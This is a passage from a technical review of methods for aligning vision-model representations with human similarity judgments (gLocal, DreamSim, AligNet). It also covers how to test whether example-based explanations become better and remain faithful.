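All distances grow or shrink by the same factor, so every nearest neighbour stays the same. The added constant $b$ doesn't affect Euclidean distances, because it moves all points equally, but it can change cosine similarities, because it moves the points relative to the origin.

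A linear map close to $\gamma I$ can change which of two examples is nearer to the input only if their original distances from it are similar. Suppose the map stretches no direction more than 1.5 times as much as any other. An example at distance 1 from the input then stays closer than every example that was more than 1.5 away. If the butterfly photograph's better match was much further away than the one the program chose, correcting the choice needed a map further from $\gamma I$.

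The terms that protect CLIP's performance on other tasks therefore also preserve the neighbours that confuse people. For about three quarters of the ImageNet photographs, the nearest image in the gLocal representation is the same as in CLIP's original representation. Nobody asked people whether the new nearest images for the remaining quarter looked better. The researchers show neighbours for nine photographs and judge gLocal's arguably better than the naive map's where the two differ, but generally similar to the originals.

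The naive map changes 88% of nearest neighbours, but it isn't a good alternative because, in the same pictures, it seemed not to reflect pose, colour or the number of objects. Someone comparing two photographs of moths would look at these features.

A developer who wants better examples within a class has to train the map on comparisons within that class. The bird results suggest that a linear map can learn from fairly similar images, although Attarian and colleagues tested how well it predicted people's choices, not which neighbours a search would retrieve. The identity penalty is still useful because it protects features that the comparisons provide no evidence about. The local term is harder to justify because it treats the network's existing neighbours as correct and penalises the map for promoting a better match. The developer should choose the penalty's strength using photographs left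 out of training, and would still have to decide whether the classifier should also use the corrected representation.

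## Fine-tuning large vision models on human similarity

A linear map can only reweight and mix what a network already represents, which may be why gLocal didn't work reliably on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Fine-tuning continues a network's training and changes its weights, so the network can also learn new features. But a vision network often has 87 million weights or more, while the 4.7 million THINGS answers concern only 1,854 photographs. A network that large can learn the answers about those photographs without improving on any others. DreamSim changes fewer than 1% of the weights, which limits how much the network can memorise. AligNet uses the THINGS answers to correct one model, then trains other networks on that model's answers to ten million new questions.

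### DreamSim and the NIGHTS triplets

THINGS compares different kinds of object, while some older datasets compare small patches of an image before and after blurring or added noise. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, wanted judgments about what lies between these extremes, such as pose, viewpoint, colour, shape and the number of objects. They built a dataset called NIGHTS in four steps:

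1. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, produced 100,000 triplets. The three images in a triplet came from the same prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category name, so they show the same kind of thing in different ways.
2. Crowdworkers saw one image as the reference and chose which of the other two was more similar to it.
3. The researchers repeated this for up to ten rounds and dropped a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed. They also discarded all answers from the roughly 20% of participants who failed a check in which one candidate was the reference image itself.
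4. They kept the triplets with at least six unanimous votes. This left 20,019, with an average of seven votes each.

Each question in NIGHTS compares two candidate images with a reference image of the same kind. A program searching for the moth most similar to a given moth makes much the same comparison, so NIGHTS is better suited than THINGS to nearest-neighbour explanations, although its images are synthetic.

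Requiring unanimity also makes the questions easier. The best possible score on THINGS is about 67% because people disagree, whereas on NIGHTS it is close to 100%. Some contested triplets will have remained by chance, since even if only 80% of people prefer one candidate, there is a 21% chance that all seven votes go to it. But about four fifths of the original triplets were removed, and many of them presumably showed two candidates about equally similar to the reference. A program that picks one moth from hundreds will often have to choose between candidates this close, and NIGHTS provides little evidence of how people would choose.

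For a reference $x$, a chosen image $x^+$ and a rejected image $x^-$, Fu and colleagues minimise

$$\max\big(0,\;d(x,x^+)-d(x,x^-)+0.05\big)$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance. This is a hinge loss, named after the shape of its graph, which slopes down and then stays flat at zero. It has the same form as the triplet loss in the butterfly study by Liu and colleagues, with a different distance and a smaller margin.

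To change few weights, the fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves each pretrained weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices. With an inner dimension of 16, training adjusts 24,576 numbers for a 768-by-768 matrix instead of 589,824. Overall, it adjusted about 0.67% of each network's parameters. LoRA matched people's choices better than either fine-tuning all the weights or training a small extra network on top of a frozen one.

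The final model combines the representations of DINO (which learned from images without labels), CLIP, and OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP). It agreed with people on 96.2% of test triplets, compared with about 90% for DINO before any fine-tuning. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect agreement scores 100%, that is an increase from about 80% to about 92%.

Fu and colleagues also removed parts of the images to see what DreamSim's similarity scores depend on. The main object mattered more than the background, and colour and layout mattered more than they do for ordinary embeddings. The naive linear map trained on THINGS seemed to lose features like these, so DreamSim looks like a better starting point for comparing two photographs of moths.

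### Better retrieval, worse classification

*When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training on NIGHTS also makes a representation more useful for other tasks. It compares five vision models and the three-network combination before and after this fine-tuning.

Retrieval improved most consistently. In one test, the program had to find the garment in a customer's photograph among 21,438 shop photographs, and all six representations got better at this. For the three-network combination, the first result was correct 23.4% of the time, up from 13.5%. In another test, the program estimated how many objects an image contained from the counts in its nearest neighbours. The error fell in 35 of 36 comparisons. On one dataset, CLIP's average error fell from 1.09 to 0.81 objects. Sundaram and colleagues think this happened because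 many NIGHTS triplets differ in the number of objects, so people's choices reflected those differences.

They also fine-tuned DINO and its successor DINOv2 in a way that trained the representations of individual image patches. This improved segmentation (assigning every pixel to an object or surface) in 16 of 20 comparisons and depth estimation in 27 of 36. In the other four segmentation comparisons, DINOv2 got worse on datasets that its original training had drawn on.

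One experiment resembles an example-based explanation with a model in place of the user. For each new image, a program retrieved the three nearest labelled images and put them in the prompt of OpenFlamingo, a model that handles both images and text, which then classified the new image. OpenFlamingo was more accurate in several fields, including retinal imaging, when the neighbours came from the fine-tuned representations. But a model, like a person, can do well by copying the most common label among the neighbours, so the result doesn't show that the neighbours were easier to compare with the new image.

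Classification of ordinary photographs got worse. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that this happens on fine-grained tasks because images that look alike can belong to different categories. The NIGHTS answers don't directly contradict class labels, since all three images in a triplet come from the same category. But if training gives more weight to pose and colour, a butterfly and a moth that share both will move closer together. A classifier built on this representation might therefore find neighbours that look more similar but assign more wrong labels. An obvious remedy is to train on class labels at the same time, as in the butterfly study, though Sundaram and colleagues didn't test it.

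To check whether any extra training would have helped, they repeated the fine-tuning with the same number of triplets from other sources. Triplets made from ImageNet labels and triplets of distorted image patches changed counting and garment retrieval very little, and THINGS triplets made both worse. What people compare therefore matters a good deal. THINGS judgments compare different kinds of objects, such as an aeroplane, an elephant and a football, and don't seem to teach a network to tell which two jackets are the same.

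Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, found a similar difference in an unrelated task. They trained a program to identify images from existing recordings of electrical brain activity in ten people, who had viewed each image for a tenth of a second. With 200 candidate images, accuracy was 28.6% using CLIP's original representation and 42.5% using CLIP fine-tuned on NIGHTS. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on NIGHTS raised accuracy from 20.6% to 41.9%. Representations corrected with gLocal, which learns from THINGS, did about as well as the originals or slightly better. Rajabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the brief viewing time, which captures early impressions such as shape and colour that NIGHTS covers better. The advantage was much smaller when the program decoded recordings from a person it hadn't trained on. CLIP's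 accuracy then rose from 7.9% to 11.4%, and the three-network combination didn't improve.

### Human judgments before pretraining

All these studies start with a network that is already trained. In *Beginning with You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead trained a randomly initialised image network on NIGHTS first, with the same hinge loss, then used it as the starting point for ordinary CLIP training on 15 million captioned images. Training on the human data added about 3 hours of processor time to a run of about 3,800 hours.

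They tested the new network by zero-shot classification, in which the network picks the class name that best matches an image without any training on that task. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 18.9%, compared with 15.1% for a network that started from random weights. The new network did better on 23 of 29 benchmarks, did worse on five and tied on one. For flower species, accuracy rose from 18.7% to 26.7%. For aircraft models, both networks scored below 2%.

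These gains are hard to attribute to human judgment. Hu and colleagues point out that a lucky or unlucky random start can shift ImageNet accuracy by several percentage points, about the size of their gain, and their results table gives one score per network. The 29 benchmarks all test the same two networks, so a lucky start could have improved most of the scores at once. They also didn't compare against a model first trained on the same images with scrambled human answers. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues ran a control of that kind for gLocal. It would take little compute here for the first stage, but much more for the 3,800 hours that follow.

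For explanations, the more important unknown is whether a network keeps its human-like similarities as it trains on 15 million captioned images. The benchmarks measure how well images match class names and captions, so a network could lose those similarities and still finish with higher accuracy because it had a better starting point.

### How AligNet produces ten million answers

AligNet, which appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, deals with the shortage of human data by distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues proceeded as follows:

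1. They took a large model trained on images and captions, SigLIP-So400m, and fitted a linear correction to the THINGS answers, with gLocal's identity penalty to limit the changes. The corrected model is the teacher.
2. They computed the teacher's representations of about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and grouped nearby ones into clusters.
3. They sampled ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
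4. For each triplet, they converted the teacher's three pairwise similarities into probabilities with a softmax. These probabilities are the simulated human answer.
5. They fine-tuned several pretrained networks, the students, to give the same probabilities.

The teacher is trained to match how uncertain people are as well as what they choose. Most THINGS triplets have only one answer, which can't show whether the choice was obvious or close, so the researchers estimated this with VICE. VICE learns an average and a spread for every number in an object's representation. The researchers used these to sample 50 versions of the representations, then averaged the probability of each answer across them. For a cat, a dog and a candelabra, the three possible answers might have probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, while for a knife, a table and a candelabra the probabilities might be much more even.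 Fitting the correction to these probabilities raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%.

Clustering makes the questions more informative. Three random ImageNet photographs nearly always show unrelated things, but when two come from the same cluster, they have something in common that the third lacks. Students trained on random triplets were consistently worse at learning new classes from single examples. Choosing the pair by ImageNet label worked as well as choosing it by cluster, so clusters mainly matter for images without labels.

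If $p_c$ is the teacher's probability that pair $c$ is the most similar and $q_c$ is the student's, the loss for one triplet is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\sum_{c=1}^{3}p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose a triplet contains a lizard, a dog and a fern. The teacher's similarities are 2 for lizard and dog, 0 for lizard and fern, and 0 for dog and fern. The student, which has learned to rely on texture and background, gives 1, 1 and 0.

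| Pair | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 0.787 | 0.422 | 0.490 |
| Lizard and fern | 0.107 | 0.422 | −0.147 |
| Dog and fern | 0.107 | 0.155 | −0.040 |

The loss is about 0.30. Training lowers it by moving the lizard closer to the dog and away from the fern. It also pushes the dog and the fern apart, but much less. These changes stop when the model's probabilities match the teacher's. If the target were just "fern" instead of the teacher's probabilities, the loss would keep falling as the fern moved further away, even on triplets where people are unsure.

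The example divides both models' similarities by a temperature of 1 before the softmax. In training, the teacher's temperature was 1 and the student's was 100, so the student's similarities had to differ by 200 to match a difference of 2 in the teacher's. The similarities are sums of products over hundreds of unscaled numbers, so they can differ by that much.

A second term penalises changes to the student's weights:

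$$\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the student's current weights and $\theta^*$ is its pretrained weights. Like the identity penalty on a linear map, this term preserves what the student already represents when changing it would not help fit the triplets.

The researchers also tried fine-tuning students directly on THINGS. In almost every setting, this made them worse at learning ImageNet classes from one example. Even on THINGS itself, they scored lower than students trained with AligNet, which suggests that they had memorised the training answers. Sundaram and colleagues also reported damage from training on THINGS triplets. The same human judgments can therefore help or harm a network, depending on whether training uses them directly or first extends them to many more images.

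### Results on THINGS and Levels

Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS rose for all seven student models, from an average of 41.5% to 61.1%. The ImageNet classifiers gained the most. One of them, ViT-B, rose from 34.9%, barely above guessing, to 60.5%, while a linear correction of the same network reached only 45.5%. So the classifiers could learn the missing structure once training could change their weights.

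Random THINGS triplets reveal little about fine detail, so the Levels questions are more informative. Each Levels question was given to five of the 473 participants. Of the three question types, the fine questions, which show three photographs from one category, are the most similar to choosing among moths.

The table shows how often each student matched the majority answer before and after AligNet. CapPa learned by writing captions for images, and DINOv1 and DINOv2 learned without labels. The three ViT models are ImageNet classifiers of increasing size.

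| | Coarse | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.1 → 67.1% | 51.3 → 58.9% | 92.2 → 93.8% |
| ViT-B | 36.1 → 67.7% | 46.0 → 60.0% | 88.7 → 94.0% |
| ViT-L | 35.5 → 68.6% | 40.8 → 59.5% | 93.7 → 94.2% |
| CapPa | 43.0 → 66.1% | 49.4 → 60.2% | 70.4 → 93.1% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 → 65.7% | 62.9 → 62.9% | 90.1 → 94.0% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 → 68.6% | 57.7 → 62.2% | 89.7 → 93.5% |
| SigLIP | 46.9 → 68.5% | 53.4 → 60.9% | 82.0 → 93.8% |
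| One person | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

In the paper's full results, ViT-L has the lowest starting scores, 35.5% and 40.8%, but the main text lists ViT-B's 36.1% and 46.0% as the lowest.

Coarse accuracy improved a lot, and all seven students ended within three points of each other. Fine accuracy improved less and stayed below the human figure. DINOv1, which was already the best on fine questions, didn't improve, but none of the others overtook it. At least by this measure, someone who wanted the best matches within a category could have used DINOv1 without fine-tuning.

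Human judgments account for less than half of the improvement on fine questions. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure without human answers by using the uncorrected teacher. Averaged over the seven students, accuracy on fine questions was 51.6% originally, 57.6% with the uncorrected teacher and 60.7% with the corrected one, so human judgments contributed about 3 of the 9 points gained. On coarse questions, the averages were 44.5%, 54.7% and 67.5%, so human judgments contributed about 13 of the 23 points.

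The training triplets helped even with fine questions, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues acknowledge is surprising because THINGS contains almost no comparisons within a category. They suspect that the teacher's own fine structure combines with the human information about broad categories. The teacher's probabilities may carry some of this structure. In a triplet of two moths and a truck, for example, the teacher gives the moths a higher probability of being the most similar pair if its representations of them are closer together. But no training triplet comes from a single cluster, so the student is rarely trained directly on which of two moths is more like a third.

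Ratings of similarity within categories, which Peterson and colleagues had collected earlier, show much the same pattern. ViT-B's average rank correlation with people rose from 0.23 to 0.45, but training with the uncorrected teacher alone brought it to 0.42. DINOv1 stayed at about 0.47. The benefits appeared for animals and cars, but there was no clear difference between the training methods for fruit, furniture and vegetables. The researchers think this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles. If they're right, a developer working with an unusual kind of image shouldn't expect the training to help much.

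### Why a model can score above human agreement

After AligNet, every student scored above the human figure on both coarse and boundary questions. These scores measure agreement with the majority, so they don't show that the students judge similarity better than people do. A student's score is how often it matches the majority of five people, while the human figure is how often one person matches the majority of the other four. One person often departs from the majority because of individual taste or a lapse of attention, and a model that has learned the most popular answers does so less often.

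A model can score higher than the human agreement rate, so a student model that scores 68% on the coarse questions may still be well short of the best possible score. For example, suppose 60% of people would pick the same image in a triplet and 20% would pick each of the other two. A model that always picks the most popular image will match the majority of five people about 77% of the time, if ties are settled at random, while one person will match the majority of four others only about 49% of the time.

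After AligNet, the students' uncertainty also better matched how hard people found a question. The researchers measured uncertainty by how evenly a student spread its probabilities over the three answers, and difficulty by how long people took to decide. On coarse questions, the correlation between the two rose from between about 0 and 0.2 to roughly 0.4 to 0.5. An explanation tool could use this uncertainty to warn a user that several stored examples are about equally similar to the input, although nobody has tested such a warning.

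### Learning from one example and handling unusual images

Unlike fine-tuning on NIGHTS, AligNet usually improved classification. In the hardest test, a simple classifier on top of the frozen student was trained on one labelled image per class. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. For DINOv2 on pet breeds, it increased 2.7-fold.

Students in the control, which used the uncorrected teacher, showed most of the improvement in one-shot accuracy, so the gain came mainly from imitating a strong model. The human correction added a small but fairly consistent benefit, with higher accuracy in 80 of 110 combinations.

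The students also performed better when test images differed from training images. AligNet improved every model on all four datasets that test a classifier on unfamiliar members of a broad category. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The average gain across all the models and ImageNet variants tested was 2.6 points. Results were mixed for blurred or noisy images and for drawings and sculptures, where the SigLIP models got slightly worse. SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, gained little or nothing on the ImageNet variants, so better pretraining may leave less for AligNet to add.

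A network that started from random weights and learned only from AligNet triplets scored nearly as well as the others on THINGS. But with one labelled image per class, it classified only about 27% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. Broad similarity seems fairly easy to teach, and Mehta and Bonner taught it using coarse labels, without any human similarity judgments. Example-based explanations need both broad similarity and the ability to recognise particular classes, which takes other training.

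### What this leaves open for explanations

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues didn't test explanations on people, but in their closest experiment, 49 people rated the similarity of 200 pairs of photographs, each pair from a single ImageNet category. The researchers chose the pairs on which two versions of ViT-B disagreed most, one trained with the human-corrected teacher and one with the uncorrected teacher. People's ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the human-corrected version's similarities and −0.12 with the uncorrected version's. All 49 participants gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the human-corrected version placed closer together.

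This is good evidence that the human correction meaningfully changes similarities within a category. But the instructions told people to judge content and ignore superficial visual features, while someone comparing a moth with its nearest neighbour does nearly the opposite. Extreme disagreements are also unrepresentative of the pairs a search would retrieve, and the comparison didn't include the original ViT-B. Photographs from the same category generally moved closer together after AligNet. That should make a neighbour from the wrong category less likely, but it doesn't ensure that the nearest moth is the one a person would choose.

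The paper names three other limits. The students use the same similarities in every context, although Born and colleagues have since shown that adding context to aligned models raises their agreement with people by about nine points. People also differ from one another, including across cultures, and AligNet learns one pooled standard. Finally, human judgments contain mistakes and contradictions, so perfect agreement with them may not be desirable. In a medical tool, for example, a network that learned to overlook whatever crowdworkers overlook could lose a sign of disease. Whether alignment makes a network's individual features easier to interpret is a separate question, which Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) test in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

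A developer who uses one of these models to find examples has to run the classifier on the fine-tuned representation too. This requires training a new classification head, because the old one was trained on the old representation. If DreamSim were used to find examples for another network's predictions, the examples and the labels would come from different representations, which is the arrangement that Liu and colleagues called persuasion. After training the new head, the developer should check accuracy on close classes, where training on NIGHTS can reduce it, and ask people about the neighbours that the new representation retrieves.

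## Testing whether aligned explanations are better and still faithful

A higher score on human similarity judgments doesn't prove that a model's explanations have improved. The score may be based on comparisons unlike those in a neighbour search. One linear correction, for example, raised agreement on THINGS but left three quarters of the nearest neighbours unchanged. Even if the new neighbours look more similar, they may lead people to accept more wrong predictions. The examples may also look right when the model's prediction depends on something else, such as a mark a scanner leaves in the corner of an X-ray.

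Asking people whether they like the explanations isn't enough to show whether the explanations are better or faithful either. When Ford and Keane replaced nearest neighbours with typical digits, the share of correct judgments rose from 65% to 70%, and the time per item fell from 15.7 to 12.9 seconds. Yet people rated the two kinds of explanation about equally helpful and reported similar trust in the system. Kim and colleagues report that participants in the *HIVE* studies found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians about written and visual explanations. They found that 88% thought it important that an AI system explain its diagnosis, but half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

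### A test procedure

Suppose a developer has an old model and an aligned one, each with its own classifier. A reasonable test would go like this:

1. Show people an input with two examples from the same class, one retrieved by each model, and ask which looks more like the input. If the real display includes examples from other classes, compare those in the same way.
2. Have new participants make the actual decision with the actual display. Assign them at random to see old neighbours, aligned neighbours, random examples from the same classes, or no examples. Score the cases that the model gets right separately from those it gets wrong.
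3. Ask other participants to predict the model's output, including its output after a stated change to the input.
4. Without any participants, change a suspected cue in many inputs and count how often the model's label changes.

Comparison with the group that sees random examples shows whether nearness matters, which is worth testing because random examples beat the classification-only neighbours in the butterfly study by Liu and colleagues. To find out whether any of the displays helps, we can compare them with the group that sees no examples.

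People can also score above chance without informative explanations, as *Capability ≠ Interpretability* found when it checked an older test of vision models. In that test, people saw images that strongly activate some part of a network and images that barely do, then picked which of two new images would activate it strongly. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. Accuracy was still 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, above the 50% expected from guessing, because people could still rule out the wrong answer. The ResNet had the higher original score, 83% to the transformer's 80%, but the transformer scored further above its baseline.

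Scoring right and wrong predictions separately matters because one overall figure can hide a serious loss. If the model is right in a share $a$ of cases, and people accept a share $h$ of its right predictions and reject a share $r$ of its wrong ones, their accuracy is

$$a\,h+(1-a)\,r$$

If a model is right 95% of the time, a new display that raises $h$ by 2 points and lowers $r$ by 30 points changes accuracy by 1.9 − 1.5 = +0.4 points. Accuracy rises slightly even though people miss many more of the model's errors. An ordinary sample also contains few wrong predictions. For example, 300 cases from a model that is right 97% of the time include about nine. The developer should add more wrong predictions to the sample, then weight the results by how often right and wrong predictions occur in use.

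In the prediction task, people should see equally many examples from each class, so that they can't succeed by counting labels. The model should be wrong in half the cases, so that someone who always expects it to be right scores 50%. Asking how the model would respond to a changed input is the most demanding version, because participants have to know which features affect the label. Still, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model would respond to such changes.

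### How many comparisons a small preference needs

In the butterfly study, people preferred the aligned neighbour 53% of the time. Before running a test like this, the developer should work out how many comparisons it takes to distinguish 53% from 50%. The usual standard is 80% power, which means that if the true preference is 53%, the test detects it four times out of five. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent comparisons is

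$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.53\times0.47}}{0.53-0.50}\right)^2=\left(\frac{1.40}{0.03}\right)^2\approx 2{,}200$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a larger preference takes far fewer comparisons, about 780 for 55% and 190 for 60%.

Liu and colleagues had 30 people judge the same 40 photographs, for a total of 1,200 comparisons. Even if the comparisons had been independent, the statistical power would have been only about 55%, and they weren't independent, because each photograph was judged 30 times. If the true preference varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 20 points, using 40 photographs adds a standard error of 20/√40, or 3.2 points, which is larger than the overall preference. Having more people judge the same photographs wouldn't reduce this error.

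Adding photographs increases power more than collecting extra answers about each one. With the same variation, reaching 80% power takes about 2,200 photographs judged once each, or about 715 photographs judged five times each (roughly 3,600 answers). Either plan should spread the questions over many participants, because one person's answers also tend to resemble each other. If both models retrieve the same example for an input, the developer can count a tie without asking anyone.

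A 53% preference for the aligned neighbour may not be worth detecting. It would result if everybody preferred the aligned neighbour for 6% of the photographs and split evenly on the rest. A developer who would switch models only for a preference of 60% can run a much smaller test.

### Do aligned models have features that people understand?

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026) is the closest thing to a broad comparison of human alignment with interpretability. It tested six vision transformers, a common type of image network. The small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from class labels. DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP are foundation models, large models pretrained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. These four are all about the size of ViT-B.

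The study examined features, which are patterns that a network detects, such as a red light or part of a turtle's shell. A single number in a representation often responds to several unrelated patterns, because networks pack many features into fewer numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that separates them. For most of these models, it expands a list $x$ of 768 numbers, which represents one patch of an image, into a list $z$ of 7,680, and then rebuilds the original from it:

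$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d z+b_d$$

TopK keeps the 38 largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training makes the rebuilt list $\hat x$ as close as possible to $x$. Since only 38 entries can describe any one patch, each entry tends to specialise in one pattern, and the researchers treat it as a feature.

They chose 559 photographs and, for each one, took the three features that mattered most to each model's prediction. Participants learned about a feature from a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, with heatmaps marking where it appears in them. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. Others described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

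For the clicks, a score of 50 is chance and 100 means the click landed on the strongest spot. Software scored the descriptions by how well they matched the photographs (chance is 0.19) and by how much different people's descriptions agreed.

| | Clicks | Match | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
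| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Every foundation model scored below ViT-B on all three measures of understanding. People were most confident about DINOv2, which scored lowest on clicks and agreement, so confidence was as poor a guide to understanding as helpfulness ratings were for the digits.

Interpretability correlated with coarse agreement on THINGS for all three measures (0.84 to 0.85), but the correlation was weaker on the coarse Levels questions (0.60 to 0.71) and not statistically significant. Fine-grained agreement had no clear relationship with interpretability on either NIGHTS or Levels, with correlations between −0.47 and 0.26. Performance on classification and other visual tasks didn't predict interpretability. The best predictor was how tightly a feature concentrates in one part of the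 image, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99.

A correlation of 0.85 across six models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.98, and the study reports 27 such correlations, so one or two could pass the usual significance threshold by chance. Coarse alignment may also simply accompany concentrated features, as the paper notes. These correlations do not test causation. To do that, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a network on human judgments and another on the same material without them, as in AligNet's control, then run both tasks on both copies.

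The result is also weak evidence about which neighbours a search would retrieve. A feature is one pattern, but the distance between two images adds up their differences across all features. People could understand every feature of a moth classifier and still be surprised by which moth it retrieves as nearest, because differences in the antennae might make up most of the distance. Fine-grained similarity matters most for choosing among moths, but it wasn't associated with interpretability here.

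### When one model predicts and another picks the examples

Letting a second model, trained on human judgments, choose the examples is the arrangement that Liu and colleagues called persuasion. If $\hat y$ is the classifier's label for input $x$, $D_{\hat y}$ is the set of training examples with that label, and $d_h$ is the second model's distance, the program shows

$$\arg\min_{x'\in D_{\hat y}} d_h(x,x')$$

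The formula uses only the classifier's label. Two classifiers that both label an X-ray "pneumonia" will therefore get the same supporting X-ray, even if one used the lungs and the other used the scanner's mark. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones and warns that optimising for human evaluation can build people's biases into explanations at the expense of transparency.

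A simple test checks whether a similarity ranking depends on what the model learned. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) ranks all training examples by similarity to an input, first with the trained model and then with a copy whose weights are random. A measure fails if the two rankings closely agree. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity on the last hidden layer both passed, while distances between raw inputs failed. A separate retrieval model fails completely, because swapping the classifier leaves its ranking unchanged. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since features unrelated to the label can still make an example nearest.

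Hanawa and colleagues also ran a basic check of whether the nearest examples belonged to the right class. Cosine similarity on the last layer found an example of the predicted class 89% of the time on average. When they randomly merged the original classes into two large ones and trained on those, the nearest example came from the same original class only 64% of the time. Comparing gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's weights in training, raised these figures to 99.6% and 75%. Using gradients could therefore improve the examples without a second model, although class membership is a crude substitute for asking people.

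### Three remedies

One remedy is the shared representation that Liu and colleagues trained, which connects the examples to the classifier. This connection is weak at ordinary distances, and training on human similarity judgments can weaken it further, as the X-ray case below shows.

A stricter remedy is to predict from the neighbours themselves. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) train a language model as usual, discard its final classification layer, and give its representations to one of three simpler methods. With $k$ nearest neighbours, the input gets the most common label among the $k$ closest training texts. A decision tree sorts the input into a group of training texts and assigns that group's most common label. L-means divides the training texts into a few clusters and gives the input the most common label in the nearest cluster. In each case, the developer can list exactly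 which examples determined the label.

The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, on two tasks: judging whether a statement is toxic (ToxiGen), and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither (e-SNLI).

| | Original accuracy | Neighbours | Tree | L-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, BART | 80.9% | +0.7 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| ToxiGen, DeBERTa | 82.8% | +1.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
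| ToxiGen, Flan-T5 | 81.4% | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| e-SNLI, BART | 90.3% | +0.1 | −0.9 | −2.8 |
| e-SNLI, DeBERTa | 91.8% | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| e-SNLI, Flan-T5 | 90.9% | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Of the 48 comparisons for each task, which covered accuracy and three other measures, 6 showed a statistically significant difference on ToxiGen and 13 did on e-SNLI. Three of the six on ToxiGen favoured the simpler method. The loss in accuracy is therefore small, but accuracy alone can be misleading here too. With DeBERTa on ToxiGen, voting by neighbours raised accuracy by one percentage point but lowered the share of toxic statements caught from 74% to 68%.

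Because the examples determine the label, someone can contest a decision by contesting the examples. Su and colleagues looked for sets of training texts whose removal would reverse a prediction, and with nearest neighbours they found one for every test input. The median set contained 211 texts on ToxiGen and about 78 on e-SNLI, more than anyone would read on a screen. Showing only three of the neighbours that determined the label makes the explanation simpler but less complete.

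Another limit is that the method explains the vote, not the original network, whose answer may differ. It also doesn't explain why the network placed those examples close to the input, so the distances may still reflect a shortcut the network learned. And neighbours from an ordinary representation can look as odd as the butterfly's neighbours did. A developer could address this by choosing the voting neighbours from a human-compatible representation. Su and colleagues didn't test any version of the method with users.

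The easiest remedy is to keep the classifier and the separate search but disclose the separation, for example with a note that another program chose these similar-looking cases and that they don't show how the label was reached. This is honest, and a past case with a known diagnosis can still be useful evidence. But people may not take the note into account. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eiband and others in which explanations with no information about the recommendation produced about as much reported trust as real ones. A developer who relies on a note should test whether people who see it still believe that the examples explain the label. Showing the closest cases from every class before revealing the prediction would probably help more than the wording of the note.

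### Should developers tune explanations to people?

Liu and colleagues think explanations have to fit human perception, because users can't learn anything from an example if they can't see why it's relevant. Hatherley and colleagues go further and defend explanations that only approximate the model's reasoning. They point out that human experts also explain their judgments without describing how they actually reached them, and that scientific models can improve understanding even though they are literally false. They cite a 2024 study in which radiologists' accuracy at finding lung lesions was 4.7 points higher when they saw heatmaps alongside the AI's output.

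Critics reply that approval is the wrong goal. Hatherley and colleagues quote one group who call such explanations "fool's gold" because they rationalise an output without giving real understanding. The danger may be greater with language models, which can write a fluent reason for any answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites several studies in which people found such reasons persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

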